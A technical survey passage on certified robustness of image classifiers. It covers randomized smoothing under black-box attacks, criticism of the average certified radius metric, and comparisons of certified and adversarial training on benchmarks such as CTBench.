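Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, tested smoothing as a practical defence against black-box attackers, who can submit images and see the returned labels but have no access to the network. They attacked 200 random ImageNet images. They smoothed a normally trained ResNet50 with σ = 0.05, which lowered accuracy by 3%, and with σ = 0.15, which lowered it by 12%. They also smoothed a version retrained on noisy images with σ = 0.25, which again lowered accuracy by about 12%.

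The three attacks used up to 2,000 queries per image, although 1,000 were usually enough for good results. HopSkipJump finds a point on the decision boundary and estimates the boundary's direction there from the labels of many noisy versions of that point. SurFree uses the boundary's shape instead of making this estimate. RayS, designed mainly for the ℓ∞ norm, searches for a good direction from the original image and measures the distance in that direction at which the label changes.

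The average ℓ2 attack distances were at least 30 times the certified radii. Raising σ lowered accuracy without making the classifier noticeably harder to attack. The noise-trained network with σ = 0.25 was about as accurate and as resistant as the ordinary one with σ = 0.15, although its certified radii were larger. Against RayS, it did worse than the ordinary network without any smoothing. Using more noisy copies per vote also raised the certified radii, but all three attacks then found smaller perturbations. Maho and colleagues conclude that the settings that give large certificates often conflict with those that make a good defence.

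If an attack finds an adversarial input at 30 times the certified radius R, the nearest adversarial input could be anywhere from 1 to 30 times R away. Cohen and colleagues' white-box attack, also on a noise-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, found an adversarial input within 2R for 53% of their images. If their images are typical, the black-box attacks overestimated the minimum distance by a factor of 15 or more for about half of the images. The two experiments used different images and perhaps different numbers of copies for certification, but that is unlikely to explain so large a factor. When all copies agree, reducing their number from 100,000 to 100 shrinks the radius by a factor of only 2.5.

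Work with SmoothAdv also casts doubt on Maho and colleagues' finding that noise training added little. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) used SmoothAdv to separate the effects of smoothing and noise training. They found that noise training alone made networks more robust and that smoothing was ineffective without it. The two studies used different models and settings, but attacks that stop far from the nearest adversarial input could easily miss a real difference between two classifiers.

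The distance also depends on the attack when the attacker has gradients. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the certificates to find smaller perturbations. No adversarial input lies within the certified radius of the original image, so their attack takes steps long enough to leave that region at once. After it finds a wrongly labelled point, it computes a certified radius there too. If the point is 1.0 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.2, then every point less than 0.2 away has the same wrong label, so the attack can move almost that far back toward the original. Repeating this step shortens the perturbation further. They report a median perturbation more than 10% smaller than those of comparable attacks. The final point must have a nonzero certified radius as well as a wrong label, which keeps it slightly beyond the boundary.

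### Larger certificates for the same classifier

Weak attacks are only part of the explanation for what Maho and colleagues found. A larger σ can also raise the certified radius without changing any decision. Take a base classifier with a flat boundary, for which Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves every decision the same. An image 2.0 away from the boundary has a minimum adversarial distance of 2.0 at every noise level. With 100,000 copies and an error risk of 0.1%, its certified radius nevertheless changes with σ:

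| σ | Certified radius | Minimum adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | about 1.97 | 2.0 |

In the first three rows, practically every copy receives the right label, so the radius is at its maximum of 3.81σ. Enough copies cross the boundary to indicate its location only at σ = 1.0. A perfect attack would find the same distance in all four cases, while the certified radius grows tenfold. The same maximum affects any average of the radii over a test set.

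The certificate describes the result of an infinitely large vote, which the number of copies, n, does not affect. Using more copies for certification only tightens the estimate of p. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) appears to involve such a case, as it attributes a gap of up to 30 percentage points to certification with only 200 copies. Changing n is therefore like changing the verifier on a fixed network, and there is no reason to expect accuracy under attack to follow the certificate.

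Real networks have curved boundaries, and there σ does change the decisions. Maho and colleagues approximate the effect with a formula from reliability engineering. If an image lies β standard deviations of noise from the base network's boundary, the probability that noise carries it across is about

Φ(−β) · ∏ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ)

where the κᵢ are the boundary's curvatures in its different directions, with distances measured in units of σ. They are positive where the wrong class's region bulges toward the image. Random noise mostly misses such a bulge, so smoothing pushes the boundary back. Small curvatures add up over many directions. With β = 1 and a flat boundary, the probability is 0.159 and the certified radius is 1σ, apart from sampling error. With a curvature of only 0.005 in each of 1,000 directions, the probability falls to about 0.013 and the certified radius rises to 2.2σ. Where the wrong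 class's region wraps around the image instead, the curvatures are negative and smoothing brings the boundary closer.

Maho and colleagues illustrate the first case with one image. They used a white-box attack to find the boundary of the unsmoothed ResNet50, then continued in the same direction. The smoothed classifier's label did not change until a distance of about 4.0 past that boundary. Smoothing can therefore defeat a perturbation made for the base network, but the direction that fools the base network is unlikely to be the shortest route to the smoothed classifier's boundary.

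A larger σ can also lower accuracy, which the radius on a single image does not measure. Gao and colleagues prove that, above a certain noise level, a network can no longer learn some labelings of the training data that it could learn without noise. In their experiments with randomly labeled data, more noise considerably lowered accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs. As σ grows, a classifier's radii can therefore increase on the images it still labels correctly while its accuracy under attack falls.

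### The ideal classifier and the sampled one

The certificate applies to an ideal classifier that uses the exact probability of each label under noise. The deployed system takes a vote over n noisy copies of the input, so it can return different labels on different runs. Maho and colleagues stress that the guarantee does not carry over exactly to this sampled classifier.

The difference between the ideal classifier and a vote of n copies matters close to the boundary. Suppose an input lies 0.1σ inside a flat boundary, on the correct side. Each copy then has a 54% chance of receiving the right label. The ideal classifier is always right, but a vote of 100 copies is wrong about one time in five. With 10,000 copies, an error is practically impossible. Exactly on the boundary, the vote is equally likely to go either way for any n.

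This randomness interferes with binary search, which all three of Maho and colleagues' attacks use. The search starts with one correctly labelled point and one wrongly labelled point, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the label changes. A single misleading vote makes the search keep the wrong half, and later steps cannot correct the error. Maho and colleagues found that the points where the search ended clustered around the true boundary only when n was large.

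The three attacks were weakened roughly in proportion to how much they relied on an exact boundary point. HopSkipJump sometimes crashed because all the noisy versions of its supposed boundary point received the same label, so it could not estimate a direction. RayS was affected least because it uses binary search only to refine its distances. This pattern suggests that voting over few noisy samples made the attacks fail, while adversarial inputs stayed about as close as before.

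A calculation supports this reading. Since no input is certain to fool a random classifier, Maho and colleagues define an adversarial input by the probability that the sampled vote changes its label. If an attacker requires a probability of 80% and the vote uses 100 copies, the input has to lie about 0.12σ beyond a flat boundary. With σ = 0.15, the extra distance is 0.018, which is tiny for an ImageNet image. An attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly may benefit from a small vote, because a point just inside the boundary will sometimes succeed. An attacker with access to the network can ignore the small vote and average over as many copies as needed.

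By contrast, Salman and colleagues found that accuracy under attack rose when the classifier used more copies. Their classifier, like that of Cohen and colleagues, abstains when the vote is too close, and they count an abstention as an error. With 100 copies and an error risk of 0.1%, it needs roughly a two-thirds majority to answer. With more copies, a narrower majority is enough, so it abstains less often. SmoothAdv does not depend on the returned labels, so using fewer copies gave the classifier no protection to offset the additional abstentions.

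If abstentions count as errors, accuracy under attack can also fall below certified accuracy without contradicting the theorem. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force frequent abstentions with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius. For a flat boundary, a classifier that votes with 100 copies abstains about half the time at a distance of 0.42σ from the boundary, and more often closer to it. With 100,000 copies, that distance shrinks to 0.013σ. For an image 0.5 from the boundary with σ = 0.25, certification with 100,000 copies gives a radius of 0.49, but if the deployed classifier votes with only 100, perturbations of about 0.39 can make it abstain half the time. A fair comparison therefore has to include both sample counts and explain how abstentions are treated.

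### How much a tighter proof recovers

Delattre and colleagues examine whether a loose certificate explains the rest of the gap. They identify two sources of looseness: the standard proof does not account for how smoothly the base network's output changes, and the confidence intervals are wider than necessary.

The standard proof allows for a base classifier that switches abruptly from one label to another at a flat boundary. If a network's output probabilities have a Lipschitz constant L, they need a distance of at least 1/L to go from 0 to 1. Delattre and colleagues prove that the worst case is then a ramp of width 1/L. Averaging a ramp over noise gives a gentler slope than averaging a jump, so an attacker has to move the input further to change the vote, and the certified radius is larger.

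The gain depends on how wide the ramp is compared with the noise. In the paper's main illustration, L = 4 and σ = 0.12, so the ramp is about twice as wide as σ. For two classes, the formula gives a radius about 18% larger than the standard one when p is just above one half, and about 15% larger at p = 0.9. If L were 1, the radius near p = 0.5 would be 3.3 times the standard one. But for the 110-layer networks trained with noise, the estimated L ranges from 3.8 to 27, and the gain is below 1% when σ matches the training noise.

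They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. The adjusted curve is closer to accuracy under PGD than the standard certified curve is, but they show this only in a plot and don't state what share of the gap the adjustment closes. The adjusted radii are not certificates, because they rely on estimates of the slope at the image itself instead of a bound on the steepest slope nearby. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the attack did not target the smoothed classifier.

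The second improvement concerns images on which no label wins more than half of the votes. The usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is then useless, but a version that compares the two leading labels can still certify something:

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.10, this gives 0.58σ. But the method has to bound the probabilities of all classes at once. The standard correction divides the permitted risk of error by the number of classes, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a total risk of 0.001 leaves only one in a million for each. Delattre and colleagues group the unlikely classes together, so they usually divide the risk among three to five groups instead.

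Grouping the classes helps only a little. When all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the largest certifiable radius rises from 2.99σ with 1,000 separate classes to 3.14σ with five groups. The simpler radius, which needs only one bound, reaches 3.20σ in that case. In Delattre and colleagues' experiments, grouping came close to the better of the two older methods across noise levels and sometimes beat both. They conclude that better intervals do not fully explain the gap.

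## The average certified radius as a ranking of models

Researchers usually rank smoothed classifiers by the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over a test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should abandon this score. They also show that a model with a much higher ACR can be less accurate under small attacks.

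### Why a single mean became the standard

A smoothed classifier's certified accuracy varies with the radius, so two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) introduced the average certified radius (ACR) in *MACER* for this reason. Their training method, also called MACER, adds a term to the loss that directly increases certified radii. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, MACER had a certified accuracy of 59% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for training on SmoothAdv examples. At a radius of 0.75, SmoothAdv was ahead, with 47% to MACER's 43%. MACER had the higher ACR, at 0.556 compared with 0.538.

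The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy C(r) against the radius r:

ACR = ∫ C(r) dr

The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy C(r), because each of the n inputs adds 1/n to C(r) at every r up to its certified radius R, and so adds R/n to the area. A percentage point of certified accuracy therefore counts equally at every radius, even at radii far larger than those of the attacks the user is concerned about.

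Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, adopted the average certified radius (ACR) to compare models that trade accuracy against robustness. They define robustness as the average minimum adversarial distance, for which the ACR is a lower bound. Researchers also used the ACR to choose which models to include in comparisons. Zhai and colleagues compared MACER with whichever of the hundreds of models released by Salman and colleagues had the highest ACR at each noise level. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, also chose the settings of competing methods by ACR. At σ = 0.25, they measured an ACR of 0.531 for MACER and 0.544 for SmoothAdv, whereas Zhai and colleagues had found a higher ACR for MACER.

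### A constant classifier can reach any ACR

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that ignores its input can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Suppose the test set has K classes. At least one input in K belongs to the most common class, and the classifier always answers with that class. All n noisy copies of every input then receive the same label, so each correctly classified input gets the maximum radius for n copies and an error risk of α, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The other inputs count as zero, which gives

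ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

As n grows, α^(1/n) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) grows without bound, so a large enough n makes the average certified radius (ACR) exceed any chosen value.

With the usual 100,000 copies per image and α = 0.001, no radius can exceed 3.81σ, so the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38σ on ten equally common classes. Increasing the number of copies raises this ACR very slowly. With σ = 1, the constant classifier needs about 24 million copies per image to reach an ACR of 0.5, and it would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ to reach 0.844, the highest ACR that Sun and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

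Raising σ is a far easier way to increase the average certified radius (ACR). At σ = 1.5 and the usual 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.57, slightly above the 0.562 of the network that Jeong and colleagues trained with σ = 0.25. Yet that network certifies 68.1% of the images at a radius of 0.25, while the constant classifier certifies 10%. Most papers compare models only at equal σ, which prevents this particular reversal, since the constant classifier's ACR is only 0.095 at σ = 0.25.

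The constant classifier's certificates are correct. Its minimum adversarial distance is infinite on every input it classifies correctly, so the average distance that Jeong and Shin use to define robustness is also infinite. But its accuracy under attack is 10% at every budget. The problem is therefore averaging distances, and a tighter proof would only make the score more misleading.

### The weight of easy inputs

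The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is now the probability of the right label under noise, rises much faster near p = 1 than near p = 0.5. Raising p from 0.750 to 0.751 adds 0.003σ to the radius, while raising it from 0.998 to 0.999 adds 0.21σ. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ, about as much as correctly classifying a previously misclassified input with p = 0.78.

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. Raising the correct-class probability of one input from 0.99 to 0.999 adds no protection against this attacker, because the input already had a certified radius of 1.16. Correcting a misclassified input so that it has a radius of 0.38 protects it from every attack within the budget, but raises the ACR by the same amount.

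Zhai and colleagues had noticed the steep slope, but treated it as a numerical problem because it makes gradients explode during training. They stopped rewarding increases in an input's radius once it reached a set limit. In their experiments the limit was 4σ, slightly above the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies. The extra term applies only to inputs that the network already classifies correctly, so it keeps rewarding larger radii for easy inputs across the whole measurable range and does nothing for misclassified ones.

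CAT-RS, the method of Jeong and colleagues, is designed to train less strictly on hard inputs. It draws four noisy copies of each training image and estimates p from the share that the network labels correctly. It then draws a random number K from a binomial distribution with four trials and probability p, and trains on the K copies with the smallest losses, or on one copy if K is zero. It adds a second loss, based on a search for the most damaging noise, only if K is four. An image with an estimated p of 1 always gets this second loss, while one with an estimate of 0.5 gets it about one time in 16.

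Jeong and colleagues justify this by citing the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Some images resemble other classes so closely that the network would have to memorise the noise to label every noisy copy correctly, which would make it less accurate on other images. That is a sensible reason to give up on images that would be misclassified anyway, but not on an image with p = 0.6, which is classified correctly and can survive a small attack.

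Sun and colleagues compared the gradient sizes of easy and hard inputs to measure how strongly each influences training. In Gaussian training, which is ordinary training on noisy images, the gradients of easy inputs were 0.45 times as large as those of hard inputs. In CAT-RS, they were 4.28 times as large. The average certified radius was 0.56 with Gaussian training and 0.76 with CAT-RS.

### A record ACR from discarding hard inputs

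To test whether a focus on easy inputs could by itself produce such gains, Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training:

- After 60 or 70 of 150 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, they permanently removed every image whose p was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ.
- They sampled the remaining images more often if their approximate certified radius contributed more to the ACR.
- For noise that the network already handled, they used PGD to look for a different noise vector of the same length that caused an error. Noise that already caused an error stayed as it was, so this extra search mainly affected easy images.

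The first change removed 9% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0. The resulting networks still had ACRs of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Over three runs, the mean ACRs were 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843, so only the lead at σ = 1.0 is clear. On ImageNet, a simpler version without the resampling achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement that the best earlier methods made over Gaussian training.

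At σ = 1.0, removing hard images alone raised the ACR from 0.534 to 0.665, while accuracy on clean images fell from 51.5% to 46.8%. With all three changes, clean accuracy fell to 42.0%. The Gaussian-trained network has a higher accuracy than this even under attack, with a certified accuracy of 44.1% at a radius of 0.25. The Gaussian-trained network is therefore more accurate than the network with all three changes under every ℓ2 attack of size 0.25 or less, apart from the small risk of error in smoothing, although its ACR is 37% lower.

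The later methods do improve certified accuracy at large radii, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge this as real progress. At a radius of 2.0, the same two networks have certified accuracies of 6.0% and 20.6%.

### Two models with the same ACR

Two models can have the same ACR but very different accuracy. For example, model A has p = 0.999 on half the inputs and misclassifies the rest, while model B has p = 0.939 on every input. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09 and Φ⁻¹(0.939) is 1.55, both have an ACR of about 1.55σ, ignoring sampling error.

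| Radius | Certified accuracy, model A | Certified accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| σ | 50% | 100% |
| 2σ | 50% | 0% |
| 4σ | 0% | 0% |

For an attack of size σ, model B is certain to be more accurate, because model A is wrong on half the inputs even without an attack. At 2σ, model A is still guaranteed at least 50% accuracy, while model B has no guarantee. If model B's base network has flat boundaries, its certified radii are exact and a perfect attack of size 2σ fools it on every input. Otherwise, it may still withstand many attacks of that size. Neither the equal ACRs nor the certified accuracies at 2σ show which model would be more accurate under a 2σ attack.

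The number of noisy copies can also change the ranking. If model A's p on its good half rises to 0.9999, its ACR with 100,000 copies is about 1.75σ, compared with 1.53σ for model B. With 100 copies, no radius can exceed 1.50σ, and the ACRs fall to about 0.75σ for model A and 0.95σ for model B, which puts model B ahead.

When most radii are at their maximum, the average radius mainly reflects σ and n. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* reports that, for one dataset and language model with 200 copies, the median radius rose from 0.456 to 0.913 to 1.826 as σ doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.0. Certified accuracy at radii of 0.05 and 0.15 stayed at 100%.

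### The ACR as a predictor at each attack size

Sun and colleagues compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10 at equal noise levels. The table gives the methods' certified accuracies for σ = 0.5. Jeong and Shin's Consistency method penalises predictions that vary between noisy copies of an image, and SmoothMix is a form of adversarial training that blends images. The last row gives the rank correlation between the ACR and certified accuracy at each radius, calculated from the figures in the table.

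| Training method | ACR | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 42.1% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 42.9% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 55.2% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% |
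| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 44.6% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Hard inputs discarded | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 38.9% | 29.0% |
| Correlation with ACR | | −0.93 | −0.74 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Among these seven models, a higher ACR goes with lower certified accuracy at small radii and higher certified accuracy at large ones. A user who expects attacks of size 1.0 could rank the models by ACR with little loss, but for attacks of size 0.25 this would nearly reverse the correct ranking. With only seven models and some tiny differences at 0.25, the exact correlations matter less than their change of sign between small and large radii.

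These correlations are with certified accuracy. Smoothed classifiers' accuracy under attack is higher than their certified accuracy, by an amount that can differ between models. At r = 0 the two are equal, because certified accuracy is then accuracy on clean images with abstentions counted as errors. The correlation of −0.93 therefore also holds for accuracy under an attack with a budget of zero.

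### The case for keeping the ACR

*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) defends the ACR as a measure of both robustness and accuracy. A larger σ lengthens some radii but causes more misclassifications, which count as zero, so the ACR does not automatically rise with σ. This is true of ordinary networks, but the constant classifier shows that counting errors as zero is not enough of a penalty, because its ACR grows in proportion to σ even though it is wrong on 90% of the inputs.

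Nandi and colleagues object to comparing methods at a fixed σ. They took a network trained by the consistency method with σ = 0.25 and certified it with σ = 0.30. Its ACR rose from 0.545 to 0.584 without retraining, while its clean accuracy fell from 74.4% to 72.8%. This ACR gain of 0.039 is more than twice MACER's original lead over SmoothAdv at the same training noise. They propose adjusting σ until the competing methods have the same clean accuracy, then comparing their ACRs.

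That would exclude the constant classifier and expose a method that raises its ACR by sacrificing clean accuracy. The certified accuracy curves could still cross at larger radii. Two models with 60% clean accuracy could have the same ACR if one had a radius of 0.5 on all its correct answers and the other had 0.9 on half of its correct answers and 0.1 on the rest. At an attack size of 0.3, the first would have a certified accuracy of 60% and the second 30%.

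### Curves and distributions in place of the mean

When n and α are fixed, Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a radius first and reporting the best certified accuracy that a method achieves there with any σ. The best noise level usually increases with the radius, so a comparison at a single σ can understate the accuracy a method can certify. Unlike the ACR, certified accuracy at a chosen radius is a guaranteed minimum for accuracy under attacks of that size.

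When n and α vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with about 100,000 noisy copies per input. This distribution determines the certified accuracy at every radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that, if sampling error is ignored, certified accuracy at radius R is the share of inputs whose p for the right label exceeds Φ(R/σ). With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.5, the threshold is Φ(1), or about 0.84.

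With fewer copies, p has to be higher to certify the same radius. Sun and colleagues give an example with σ = 1.0 and a radius of 0.5. With 100 copies and α = 0.01, an input needs a p of about 0.81, and 31.6% of the test images reach this for their own network. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the same network certifies 36.5%. They calculated the 31.6% from the stored distribution without running the network again, so a user with little computing power can check a published model this way before deploying it.

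Under this approach, one model ranks above another at a given σ only if it has a larger share of inputs above every threshold from 0.5 to 1. Many pairs then cannot be ranked. Gaussian training had the largest share above thresholds from 0.5 to about 0.65 at all three noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the network trained without hard inputs had the highest ACR of the seven but the smallest share of inputs above thresholds below 0.75. Some pairs can be ranked. For example, CAT-RS ranks above SmoothMix at σ = 0.5 and above MACER at σ = 1.0.

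Recent papers have moved away from the mean to different degrees. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports accuracy at separate radii but still chooses σ by the area under the certified-accuracy curve, which equals the ACR. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026) varies σ by input because no single noise level does well at both small and large radii. It reports its ImageNet gains by radius, with 8.6% at 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5.

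## Certified training and adversarial training compared under the same attacks

The smoothed classifiers ranked by ACR all come with certificates. Including adversarially trained networks makes for a harder test of whether certified accuracy predicts accuracy under attack, because these networks resist attacks well but are usually too hard to verify. The best data on such a mixed pool come from CTBench, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, with eight methods, and did their own tuning instead of copying older results.

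### Eight training methods on one network

Two of the methods are adversarial: ordinary PGD training and EDAC, a newer variant with an extra gradient step that helps robustness carry over to new images. The other six are certified training methods, and all of them use IBP:

- IBP training minimises the loss at the worst output that the intervals allow.
- CROWN-IBP computes the bounds on the final output with a tighter linear relaxation.
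- SABR attacks the image first, then applies IBP only to a small box around the attacked version.
- TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest.
- STAPS combines the small box of SABR with the split network of TAPS.
- MTL-IBP minimises (1 − τ) times the PGD loss plus τ times the IBP loss, where τ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The last four methods don't minimise a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. After training, a strong verifier proves robustness by splitting undecided ReLUs into cases. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for two ℓ∞ perturbation sizes.

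| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | about 0 | 72.41% | 78.71% | about 0 | 35.93% |
| EDAC | 89.18% | about 0 | 72.42% | 78.95% | about 0 | 42.48% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 48.25% | 32.59% | 32.77% |
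| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 49.96% | 35.25% | 35.69% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 66.09% | 51.49% | 35.11% | 35.54% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

Mao and colleagues attacked the two adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack and the other six with PGD plus the verifier's search for adversarial inputs. They describe the two attacks as similarly strong, with the second slightly stronger on certifiably trained networks. This difference could explain a small part of the adversarial methods' lead at 2/255, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

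### A correlation that changes sign

At 2/255, the six certified training methods have certified accuracies of 56% to 64%, and accuracy under attack is at most 3.3 points higher. The six methods rank in the same order on both measures. Mao and colleagues don't report a correlation, but the one calculated from their table is 0.995, or 0.96 without the two weakest methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP.

Adding the two adversarially trained networks changes the correlation to −0.67, because they have the lowest certified accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack. For the six methods, both terms of the covariance identity are positive, with Var(C) at 11.5 and Cov(G, C) at 3.4. For all eight, Var(C) rises to about 709, but the adversarially trained networks each have 72 points of slack, which lowers Cov(G, C) to about −810 and makes the sum about −102.

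The zeros in the table mean that the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten images for either adversarially trained network. If those ten are typical of the test set, certified accuracy could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The correlation would then be about −0.6, so the small sample doesn't explain the negative sign.

A better verifier could make the correlation positive. This would happen if both adversarially trained networks had a certified accuracy above 55%, and the correlation would reach 0.99 if a verifier could prove 71% for each. On a much smaller adversarially trained network, Chiu and Zhang's semidefinite method certified all but 1.2 points of the accuracy under attack. For CNN7, no one knows how much of the 72% accuracy under attack is real robustness. True robust accuracy is between 64.41% and 67.69% for the MTL-IBP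 network and could be anything up to 72.41% for the PGD-trained one, so the table doesn't prove that the PGD-trained network is more robust.

### Little left to predict at 8/255

At 8/255, the correlation between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is 0.99 across the six certified training methods, but it depends almost entirely on CROWN-IBP, which is about three points behind the others on both measures. Without CROWN-IBP, the correlation falls to 0.74, and the other five methods differ in certified accuracy by only 0.3 points.

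Differences that small can come from chance in training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained MTL-IBP three times in this setting and found a certified accuracy of 35.05%, plus or minus 0.90. Certified accuracy can therefore identify the one weak method at 8/255 but can't rank the other five.

PGD training loses its lead at this size, with an accuracy under attack of 35.93%, slightly below SABR and MTL-IBP. EDAC is still more than six points ahead of every certified method. The correlation over all eight networks is −0.64, but only −0.14 without EDAC.

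PGD's poor result seems to come from the training schedule. CTBench trained its PGD network for 240 passes through the data. Melis and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD for 30 passes, using a different optimiser and learning rate, and it reached 42.55% accuracy under AutoAttack. If this network replaced the one in the table, and its certified accuracy were also about zero, the correlation over all eight networks would be −0.94. The apparent tie between PGD and certified training at 8/255 therefore reflects this one baseline more than adversarial training in general.

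### What a provable network gives up

Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an image that a network misclassifies without an attack already counts as an error. At 2/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP classify fewer than 68% of clean images correctly, so they would trail PGD's 72.41% accuracy under attack even if no attack succeeded against them.

The certified methods keep a larger share of their correct answers under attack. At 8/255, the IBP network keeps 73%, compared with 54% for EDAC and 46% for PGD. But it classifies only 48.51% of inputs correctly before the attack, whereas the same architecture reaches 91.27% with ordinary training.

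Clean accuracy falls because interval bounds stay tight only in networks that avoid certain useful computations. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can change by ε. The first layer computes their sum and their difference:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂

and the output is y = h₁ + h₂, which equals 2x₁. The output can change by at most 2ε. IBP gives each hidden value a half-width of 2ε and the output a half-width of 4ε, because it ignores that the two x₂ terms cancel. Training that penalises the interval can remove the excess by making both hidden values equal to x₁. The output is then the same and IBP becomes exact, but the hidden layer no longer contains any information about x₂, which other outputs may need.

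Mao and colleagues measure this effect by propagation tightness. They replace the network with a linear function around the image, then divide the width of the best possible output interval by the width of the IBP interval. In the example, tightness rises from 0.5 to 1. A value near 1 means that IBP is almost exact, which usually requires strong constraints on the weights.

At the smaller perturbation sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best had a tightness close to zero. Their interval bounds were loose after training, so their robustness was proved with the strong verifier instead. At the larger sizes, tightness was much higher and had no clear relation to certified accuracy. Reducing regularisation at these sizes can make a network impossible to verify.

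Melis and colleagues show both effects by changing only the weight on the IBP loss. They trained networks on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using eight weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. Comparing only two of these networks could therefore suggest that higher certified accuracy predicts either higher or lower accuracy under attack, depending on the weights chosen.

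### Unstable neurons and the gap under attack

In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) argue that unstable neurons help explain why certified training does worse than adversarial training. These neurons are the ReLU units whose on/off state is undetermined, and they slow down exact verifiers.

One study compared adversarial training with four older certified methods, using the most compute-intensive version of AutoAttack on every network. In the main comparison, the certified networks' error under attack was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of the adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, and up to 20 points higher on TinyImageNet. On clean images, their error was up to 25 points higher on CIFAR-10 and up to 35 points higher on TinyImageNet.

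The gap depends heavily on the certified training method. At an ℓ∞ size of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 62.2% for adversarial training, 57.3% for COAP, which uses the tightest of the four relaxations, and 47.4% for plain IBP. CTBench found similar gaps, with MTL-IBP about 5 points behind PGD and IBP about 16 points behind.

MNIST with ℓ∞ attacks was the exception. A faster version of IBP training had higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training at every attack size, and its lead grew from 0.4 points at size 0.1 to almost 22 points at 0.4. CTBench confirms that certified training can beat adversarial training on MNIST, but by much less. At 0.3, all six certified methods had accuracy under attack between 94.29% and 94.66%, ahead of PGD's 93.83% but behind EDAC's 95.02%.

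Only 368 of the 10,000 MNIST test images separate the methods in these rankings. Mao and colleagues found that 9,180 images were certified for all six networks at 0.3 and 452 for none. If the networks' mistakes were independent, the expected counts would be about 6,816 and zero. Some images are evidently hard for every certified method, so radii are more likely to carry over from one network to another when comparing individual images than when ranking whole models.

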